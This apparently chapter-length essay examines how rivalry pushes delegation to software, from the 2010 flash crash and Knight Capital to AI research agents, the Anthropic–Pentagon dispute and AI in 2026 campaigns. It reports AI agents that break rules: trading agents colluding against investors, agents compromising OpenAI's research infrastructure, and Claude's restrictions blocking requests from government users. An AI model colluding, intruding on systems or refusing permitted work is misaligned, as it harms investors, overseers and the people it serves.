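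### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on a day when investors were already nervous, an American mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. People decided what to sell and how much, but left the pace to an algorithm. According to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the algorithm was programmed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

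This rule made sense only if heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. But WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes high-frequency traders, the firms with the fastest programs, passing contracts back and forth among themselves. If that raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the algorithm's sales target would rise from 900 a minute to 3,600, even with no new buyers.

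In 13 minutes the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts and the price fell by 5.1 per cent. By 2:45:28, less than 1 per cent of the morning's offers to buy remained. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, then rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the whole sale took about 20 minutes, so the algorithm was still selling during part of the recovery, and its orders alone can't explain the collapse.

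Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the 2010 Flash Crash but made it worse. As prices fell, these traders rushed to take the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. On a calm day this makes little difference, but during heavy selling it makes prices fall faster.

The trouble also spread to individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, and the systems now did so. This was sensible for each firm, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some of the remaining orders met placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, so shares sold for a penny or less, or for as much as $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60 per cent away from those a few minutes earlier.

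People regained control mainly after the crash. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. This was possible because a trade is an entry in a record, so the results of this kind of delegation are much easier to reverse than a missile strike.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in American shares, lost control of its software on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

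Knight had updated the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The firm needed the update to join a New York Stock Exchange scheme that started that morning. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. Knight had also moved the code that counted completed trades, without retesting the old function. When orders with this setting reached the eighth server, they switched on the old function, which began to trade with no way to tell when it had finished.

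Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because staff did not usually read messages of that kind. The faulty code then turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares by mistake. It lost more than $460 million.

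Senior staff could see the positions growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but reaching the limit did not stop the software. Staff had the formal authority to disconnect the system but no procedure for deciding when to do so. They tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

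The SEC blamed Knight's weak controls rather than competition, and having a second technician check the update might have prevented the disaster. Competition may have contributed by giving Knight a deadline, but the company could have met it and still had the update checked.

Knight itself bore most of the damage. In 2013 it merged with GETCO, another trading firm, and the SEC announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). A company considering delegating as carelessly could see what it might lose.

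### Limits the industry accepted

After the flash crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on pausing trading in any share whose price moved too far. The pauses had to apply on every exchange, because the same share trades on many of them and orders could move to one that stayed open. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, urged regulators to require uniform price limits and brief pauses across all markets for shares and related contracts.

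American exchanges now also halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, unless it does so in the last part of the session. They did this four times in March 2020. Unlike a five-second pause, which is useful mainly to other programs, 15 minutes gives people time to read the news, phone colleagues and change their programs' instructions.

A second safeguard checks orders before they reach the market. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to block orders that look mistaken or duplicated, or that would exceed the firm's financial limits. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that its controls comply. The rule already applied to Knight when its software failed. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate, but the firm had never considered in its reviews what would happen if its order-sending program malfunctioned.

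Exchanges and brokers have also adopted kill switches, which cancel a firm's outstanding orders and block new ones. European rules have required trading firms to have one since 2018. A kill switch would have let Knight stop trading before it found the fault, but only if someone had been willing to use it.

Competition had discouraged firms from adopting some of these safeguards alone. A 10-microsecond check is enough to make a firm lose a typical race, so a firm that ran the check could lose business to one that didn't. A rule that binds every firm removes most of that disadvantage. The fastest firm also remains the fastest under such a rule, which helps explain why the industry could accept it.

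The safeguards gave people back only limited authority, because software usually triggers the halts and checks the orders, using thresholds that people chose in advance. In effect, people delegated a new set of decisions to software that supervises the trading software.

### Proposals to slow trading down

Halts and checks deal with accidents but don't address the race for speed. The American exchange IEX tried to reduce that race by delaying every incoming order by 350 microseconds, which gives the exchange time to update some of its customers' prices before a sniper's order arrives.

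Budish and colleagues propose a bigger change, in which an exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then process them together at a single price. Suppose one firm is 10 microseconds faster than another. Under continuous trading, it wins every race between them. With batches, being faster matters only if a batch closes in the 10 microseconds between their orders, which would happen about once in 10,000 times. Under this system, the firms would have to compete by offering better prices.

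Batching would weaken the race for speed but wouldn't return these decisions to people, because a tenth of a second is still too short for a human trader. Rivals might compete less on speed and still delegate just as much. In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that batching would also make small flash crashes less likely, because more shares would be available at each price.

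Firms that profit from speed have an obvious reason to oppose this, and so do exchanges. a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets* summarises a talk in which Budish explained that modern exchanges earn their money from selling data and speed, and little from trading fees. An exchange that made speed worthless would damage its own business. The investors who would benefit are numerous, and a pension fund may never notice a cost of £53 on a £1 million trade.

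There are also legitimate reasons to oppose batching. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, points out that no new price can form between auctions, so news takes longer to affect prices. After Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batches to continuous trading in 2020, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, but faster traders captured more of the gains and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

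Taiwan is an imperfect test of the proposal, because its batches lasted about five seconds, some 50 times longer than the proposed tenth of a second. European exchanges offer batch auctions alongside continuous trading, but regulators found that 99.9 per cent of the orders in them copied prices set elsewhere. Such auctions can protect some investors from snipers, but they still depend on the continuous market to establish prices.

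### Programs that learn not to compete

Traders can also give a program a goal and let it learn how to trade. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several such programs have private information about what an asset is worth. A program can earn more by trading heavily on this information, but its orders move the price and reduce what the others earn. All of them would earn more if they all traded cautiously than if they all traded heavily.

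The programs used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a score for each action and increasingly chooses the highest-scoring one. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, and they could not communicate. They still learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under full competition. The extra profit came from other investors, and prices became less accurate.

In some simulated markets, the programs learned to punish one another for trading too heavily. If the price strayed too far from its usual pattern, which suggested that one of them was doing so, they all traded aggressively for a while and everyone's profits fell. This threat worked only when there was little random trading, which could hide a program's heavy trading.

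When there was more random trading, the programs reached a similar result by mistake. An aggressive order sometimes lost money through bad luck. The program then gave aggressive trading a low score and stopped placing such orders, so it had no later results to correct the score. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

The financial writer Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion". In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) asks how there can be a secret agreement if the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. His objection matters in law because competition law mainly targets agreements, but it matters less to investors, who get the same bad price either way.

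A better reason for doubt is that all the simulated traders used the same algorithm. Dou and colleagues argue that real firms may also end up with similar systems, partly because they buy from the same suppliers. They add that a firm would hesitate to adopt a better algorithm, because its rivals would copy it and everyone's profits would vanish. But copying had roughly that effect in the speed race, and firms still bought faster equipment.

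In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether such programs punish cheating. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. In their main trading test, the Q-learning programs did not react, and cheating was profitable. The programs' high profits came from the learning error, as in the noisier markets of the earlier study.

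The same researchers tested language models in this market. On a scale where 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel, GPT-5.5 scored between 0.01 and 0.04. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scored −5.1 when there was little random trading and 1.37 when there was a lot. It followed the same rule in both markets regardless of conditions, which happened to look competitive in the first and collusive in the second.

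Language models can learn to actually punish a rival's price cuts, though. In a separate pricing game, Tran and Yu trained a small model against a rival that kept undercutting it. In four of nine training runs, the model learned to match price cuts well enough to make undercutting unprofitable when it played a copy of itself. Most models given only written instructions did not do this, and several wrote about price wars but never started one.

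In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five AI sellers and five AI buyers traded for 30 rounds. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and they colluded sooner and more strongly when pressed to make more profit. Oversight by a regulator reduced the collusion. The experiment used older models such as GPT-4.1, but the effect of pressure matters because a firm that fears its rivals is likely to press its own agents for more profit.

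So competition between firms does not guarantee that their AI agents will compete with each other. This weakens the hope that rival AIs will keep each other in check, although quietly sharing profits is very different from uniting to take power.

Regulators also worry about agents that react alike. Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that AI agents could worsen price swings by acting in unison and might require new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November 2026, her colleague Jonathan Hall warned that agents could also collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). So far, the evidence for collusion comes mainly from simulations.

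### Why other rivals may find this harder

Traders could delegate so much partly because the task was narrow. A program that snipes stale quotes has to compare two prices and send a message. Its owner can count the profit at the end of the day and switch the program off if it loses money. A general can't judge targeting software so easily, because even a successful strike may do little to win the war, and it may take months to discover that a target was wrong. Trading firms could face a problem more like the general's if they let language-model agents choose their own strategies.

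Losses like Knight's also gave firms a selfish reason to install controls. Reform was slower where other people bore the losses. Exchanges agreed on trading halts within weeks of a crash that frightened investors across the market, but most still run continuous trading more than ten years after Budish and colleagues proposed processing orders in batches.

Above all, traders have a regulator. The SEC can fine a broker or impose the same rule on all competing brokers. Researchers could study the London data because Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to demand them from the exchange. But Kirilenko and colleagues report that the American futures regulator cut off academic access to its trading data after they published their first results, so they could not measure how much fast traders cost market makers. Competing armies have no regulator that could demand such records from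 both sides.

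## Competition among AI companies

AI companies delegate work to their own products. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic now give AI agents much of the work of building better AI, such as writing code, running experiments and finding out why a training run has gone wrong. This research is broader and harder to judge than the narrow task that trading firms automated, whose results they could count every evening. Each improvement in AI can also speed up the next one, so a company that falls behind may struggle to catch up.

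### How much research the companies delegate

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, the agents worked less in total than the human staff.

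The company published a second report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimated that in October its agents, working without human help, completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

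These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't mean that AI does 46 per cent of OpenAI's research. They may also understate how fast the agents are improving, if researchers give better agents harder work. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether the agents had succeeded, so it delegated part of the checking too.

At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher's daily AI use rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 according to the November report. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users' daily use at up to $23,000.

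OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents wrote. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI's staff have therefore kept formal authority over its research. Their real authority depends on how closely they examine the agents' work. A researcher who spends two hours a day checking 3.1 agent-days of work has less than five minutes for each hour of agent work. Even if she chose the project, she may have to accept results that she could verify only by repeating the work.

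METR, an outside nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has estimated how much this kind of delegation speeds up progress at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's 11-week examination of the company's research between August and October 2026. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews, studied internal data and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

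That estimate is uncertain. The main measure gave 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

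### Whether rivals are the reason

Automation on this scale does not show that rivalry caused it, because a monopolist would also like its researchers to get twice as much done. OpenAI said in September that it hopes automated research will make AI cheaper, strengthen defences against dangerous AI, and help make AI safe, and a monopolist would want these benefits too.

But a company loses much more by refusing to delegate when it has rivals. If one of two equally advanced companies doubles its pace by delegating and the other carries on as before, then after one year the second is behind by what used to be a year's progress, and after two years by two years' progress. An AI company has to start each new model from where the last one left it, whereas a trading firm that loses one race for a stale price can still win the next.

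Leaders of both companies have said they want the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal that month because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

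Both companies kept delegating research to AI. We would expect this if each preferred joint restraint to a race but thought that stopping alone would only put it behind. However, appeals for joint restraint are easy to make, and a company near the front could gain from rules that preserved the companies' current positions.

Rivalry also limits what outsiders can learn about how much research a company delegates to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the group's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers.

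Anthropic had already given a less exact public account in August, writing that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in a private version of the same document, and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

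A company can still slow down alone when it is the one in danger. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI did not need its rivals to agree, but the pause was short, and agents loose in its systems threatened OpenAI first, much as Knight Capital's faulty software mainly hurt Knight.

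Limiting one model may not slow a company much. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities, and allowed researchers to run it only in more secure environments. The following week, researchers used 59 per cent less computing power on Astra-class models, but they moved about 85 per cent of the freed computing power to other models.

### Safety policies with exceptions for rivals

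The leading AI companies publish policies on the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Some of these precautions depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

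The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some precautions to the whole industry because they would do little good if only one company took them. Whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on whether other companies do.

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to build a dangerous model without equivalent protection, but would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it was ahead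 of its rivals and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

The argument for such exceptions is that a precaution may achieve little if only one company takes it. If a rival's unprotected model already gives criminals a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a second unprotected model would raise that to 11 per cent, the second company's safeguards reduce the risk by only one percentage point. The company may also lose customers to its less careful rival.

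But every company can reason this way, and then the least careful one sets the standard for all. The danger grows with the number of companies, as with the unilateralist's curse. If the exceptions let the others follow, one company's decision to drop a precaution could lead all of them to drop it.

Conditional promises can also make it easier for companies to start restraining themselves. A company that fears being the only one to hold back might accept a limit if it could drop it when others cheated. This works only if the company knows what safeguards its competitors really use. Otherwise, a rumour about a rival's training methods might be enough to justify lowering its own safeguards.

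### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

An AI company can also try to limit what its customers delegate to AI. Claude was the first frontier AI model to run on the US government's classified networks, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. In early 2026, the Pentagon followed its new AI strategy in demanding that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human intervention.

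Amodei argues that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he does not oppose such weapons in principle. He also objected that the law leaves gaps on surveillance. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* cites his example of a government legally buying commercial data about its citizens and analysing it with AI. The Pentagon offered to include some of Anthropic's language, but a person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the company feared the military would set aside the limits in that language when it thought this necessary.

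On 27 February, after the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified network. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed its agreement had stronger safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI work, including Anthropic's.

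OpenAI said the Pentagon could not use its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes decisions automatically. The models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons themselves, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would work alongside government personnel.

However, the contract allowed any lawful use, and it barred the models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon's directive does not require human approval of each attack. The Decoder adds that a drone could receive targeting decisions from a model in a distant data centre, so keeping the model in the cloud does not guarantee that a person is involved.

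Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that anyone who expects the government to twist laws and contracts has no reason to think Anthropic's contract would have held either. This is a fair point about enforcement, but an explicit ban leaves less room for interpretation than a promise to follow the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

Anthropic sued, and because Hegseth had used two different laws against it, two courts heard the dispute. They disagreed. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's ban, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that the administration would appeal. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's other designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some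 irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). MLex (2026) reported that the appeals court in the San Francisco case then paused the government's appeal to await the result in Washington.

In August, Lin struck down the first designation. Outlook Business reports that she found evidence of retaliation against a government critic, not evidence that Anthropic could sabotage its model. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order forbidding military contractors to do business with the company. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

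On 25 September, the Washington court voted two to one to uphold the second designation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

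On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later, 17 former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations supported the request. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

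### What one supplier's refusal can achieve

On one reading, the dispute shows that suppliers can restrain a government. Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its AI, and the Pentagon then needed months to replace it. In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

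Competition for customers also helped Anthropic's side, because users angry at OpenAI could switch to a competitor. They pushed the Claude app past ChatGPT to the top of the App Store, and OpenAI responded by publishing details of its contract.

Competition between AI suppliers may instead weaken their ability to block dangerous uses. In Madison's system, a president needs the agreement of several bodies that each hold a veto, whereas a government buying AI needs only one willing supplier. If each supplier independently has a 70 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous use, a single supplier will block it 70 per cent of the time, but four will all refuse only 24 per cent of the time. This complicates Forethought's advice to buy military AI from several independent companies.

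The Decoder argues that the Pentagon would have had far fewer options if OpenAI and Google had also insisted on Anthropic's limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had asked the Pentagon to offer his company's terms to every AI company. That would have given them common limits, though weaker ones than Anthropic wanted. However, an agreement among competitors not to sell might have caused problems under competition law. Many people who worry about autonomous weapons would also still object to a few unelected executives deciding what an army may do.

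The government's response may discourage other suppliers from refusing. They have all seen what happened to Anthropic, which says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

The Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic probably did little to reduce how much authority the Pentagon gave to AI overall. Hegseth complained that a private company's rules were limiting military decisions, which is the problem Park calls stacked delegation. He gave Anthropic six months to hand Claude's work over to another provider, rather than returning the work to people.

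### Where rivals have acted together

The same companies have accepted some joint commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

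The White House could bring competitors together and give them the same deadlines, so no company had to go first. Compliance is also fairly easy to check, since it is clear whether a company has hired an auditor. And the commitments need not slow any company down. Trading firms could accept automatic checks on their orders partly because the checks didn't change which firm was fastest, and an AI company can likewise hire an auditor without falling behind its competitors. An accord that limited how much research the companies delegate to AI would be much harder to negotiate.

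Its weakness is that the commitments are voluntary, so no regulator can fine a company for breaking them the way the SEC could fine Knight Capital. Pressure on a company that ignored them would have to come from the government, which is also a major customer for military AI and has already punished one supplier for being too restrictive.

Outside evaluators offer a different way for rivals to cooperate. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models and review private evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies. Each company could decide which of its secrets METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the published report. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI agreed in November to let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire assess its work from inside.

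This arrangement eases a problem that makes arms control difficult, because a company can show an evaluator what it would never show a competitor. METR is a little like the podestà of Genoa. It belongs to none of the rival companies, took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and is too weak to take over anything. It also has a reputation to protect, since if it leaked one company's information, the others would probably stop giving it access. But the companies decide how much it sees, and Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

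Evaluators can't make a company slow down, and what they publish could even speed up its rivals. A competitor that learns Anthropic has doubled its pace may take more risks, as the weaker teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. But companies that suspect the worst of each other may already be racing, and a trusted report that a rival is moving slowly could reassure them.

Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated more directly on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement, they announced that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Both also brought forward their own adoption of newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027.

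Restraint was unusually easy in this case. Each company had made its own discovery, so neither gave up an exclusive lead by keeping quiet. Publishing the methods could have exposed their own systems and customers to attack. Each company would also notice immediately if the other published, whereas it is much harder to find out how a rival trains its models.

*The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency, which protects the most sensitive US networks, asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause. They restricted access to their findings and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not promise to stop using AI to look for more weaknesses.

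## Political parties and election campaigns

Elections are close to pure rivalry because each seat has one winner and the losers get nothing. If rivalry forces factions to delegate, campaigns should be handing decisions to AI quickly. Eisenpress (2024) predicted this in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*. He expected AI to move from targeting voters to shaping policy platforms and influencing who stands for office, because parties that used AI well would beat those that didn't. The US midterm elections of November 2026 offer some evidence about whether this is happening.

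### Who decides what in a campaign

AI now plays some part in most of a campaign's main decisions, but it has much authority over only a few of them.

| Decision | What AI does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom to contact** | Scores voters by how likely they are to vote or to be won over | Staff, guided by the scores |
| **What to say** | Makes images and videos, drafts messages, answers voters' texts | Staff for ads; often the chatbot for replies to texts |
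| **Which version to run** | Picks which ad each user of a website sees | Mostly the website's software |
| **Where to spend** | Forecasts results and bids for online advertising space | Staff for the budget; software for individual bids |
| **What to stand for** | Summarises what voters care about | The candidate and staff |

Campaigns handed much of the choice of which ad each voter sees to software years ago. A campaign typically uploads several ads to a site such as Facebook and sets a budget and a goal, and the site's software chooses who sees each one. In 2019, the computer scientist Muhammad Ali and his colleagues bought Facebook ads for Democratic and Republican candidates and aimed them at the same audiences. Facebook's software showed the ads mainly to people it predicted would agree with them, and Facebook charged more to reach the others. Both parties have delegated this decision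 to the same few companies.

Text messaging is the clearest new case of delegation. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a person nearly always writes and sends the first message, and AI takes over if the voter replies. One supplier, Convos, says its chatbots answer within 30 seconds in any language. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns give the chatbots approved material and instructions for engaging voters. But a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day, too many for staff to approve each reply, so the chatbot selects the arguments and wording.

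Candidates still decide what they stand for, but the chatbots also record voters' concerns, and campaigns use these records to shape later messages. A candidate who reads a one-page AI summary of 30,000 conversations keeps full formal authority over her platform, but the software partly determines which complaints she hears about.

### The advertising figures

Making an ad with AI gives the AI little authority. A campaign that uses AI to make a video of its opponent still chooses the scene, watches the result and decides whether to show it to voters. The large sums spent on AI-generated ads in 2026 are therefore a better measure of how much content AI produced than of how much power campaigns delegated to it.

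Advertisers spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, and about 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The increase is so large partly because the 2024 figure was only about $60,000. The $187 million is the cost of showing the ads, and most of it would have gone to broadcasters and websites whether people or AI had made the ads.

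The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found 33 AI-generated ads in its first count, in May. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the total at 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending by early September. By mid-October, the total had reached 220 ads and $137 million, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

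The researchers find these ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own judgment of which images look artificial, and they say their total is too low. Their method might also exaggerate the gap between the parties, because a fabricated video of an opponent is likely to make the news, while an AI-generated sunrise in a cheerful ad about farming could easily go unnoticed.

Many Republican ads were blunt. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that Republicans used AI to show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Other ads used deepfakes, videos that show people saying or doing things they never did. PolitiFact examined AI ads about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. By late June, those from the group Citizens for Sanity had appeared on Facebook users' screens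 about 1.4 million times.

The Wesleyan researchers found no disclosure of AI use in more than 70 per cent of the video ads they had identified by October, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) attributes this to the patchwork of state laws.

### Why Democrats did not match the Republicans

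Democrats largely avoided answering with fabricated attack videos of their own, which suggests that rivalry does not always force both sides to adopt AI. Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) describes this as a bet that voters' worries about fake content would make the videos a liability. In the two-state game, a state that refused to delegate lost ground to a rival that delegated, but a party that refuses to make deepfakes may gain ground if voters dislike them. It can also criticize its rival for using them.

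There is some evidence of a backlash against AI in campaigns. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that AI ads might backfire, as well as Americans' distrust of AI. Andrew Cuomo drew widespread criticism for AI-generated ads about Zohran Mamdani in the 2025 race for mayor of New York. He lost, though he was behind in the polls anyway. Marty Santalucia, whose company Vector Political sells AI texting, told NPR that his clients avoid publicity partly because they don't know how the public will react.

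But voters can punish a campaign for using AI only if they notice it. When most ads carry no AI label, a campaign that fears a backlash can hide its use of AI instead of giving it up.

Democrats have also used AI in less conspicuous ways. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, described himself to CBS News as "personally pretty against AI". He still used chatbots to text voters, a decision he called probably the most complicated of his campaign. He wanted more people to feel that his campaign had listened to them, a goal he could have had whatever technology his opponent used. He did not say that he was trying to keep up with his opponent.

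The two parties also face different pressures from their own supporters. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that arguments over AI's environmental footprint and its effect on jobs and unions make the technology more awkward for Democrats to use. A Democratic candidate who offends a union by using AI may lose volunteers and donations. So disagreements inside a party can make its campaigns less likely to delegate to AI, even when competition with the other party encourages it.

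Campaigns also have a selfish reason to be cautious with AI, since a chatbot's mistakes would mostly hurt their own candidate. Nathan Rifkin, who helps run a company that provides texting services to progressive groups, thinks the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits, because a chatbot can give voters false information or be led into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice.

### How persuasive AI is

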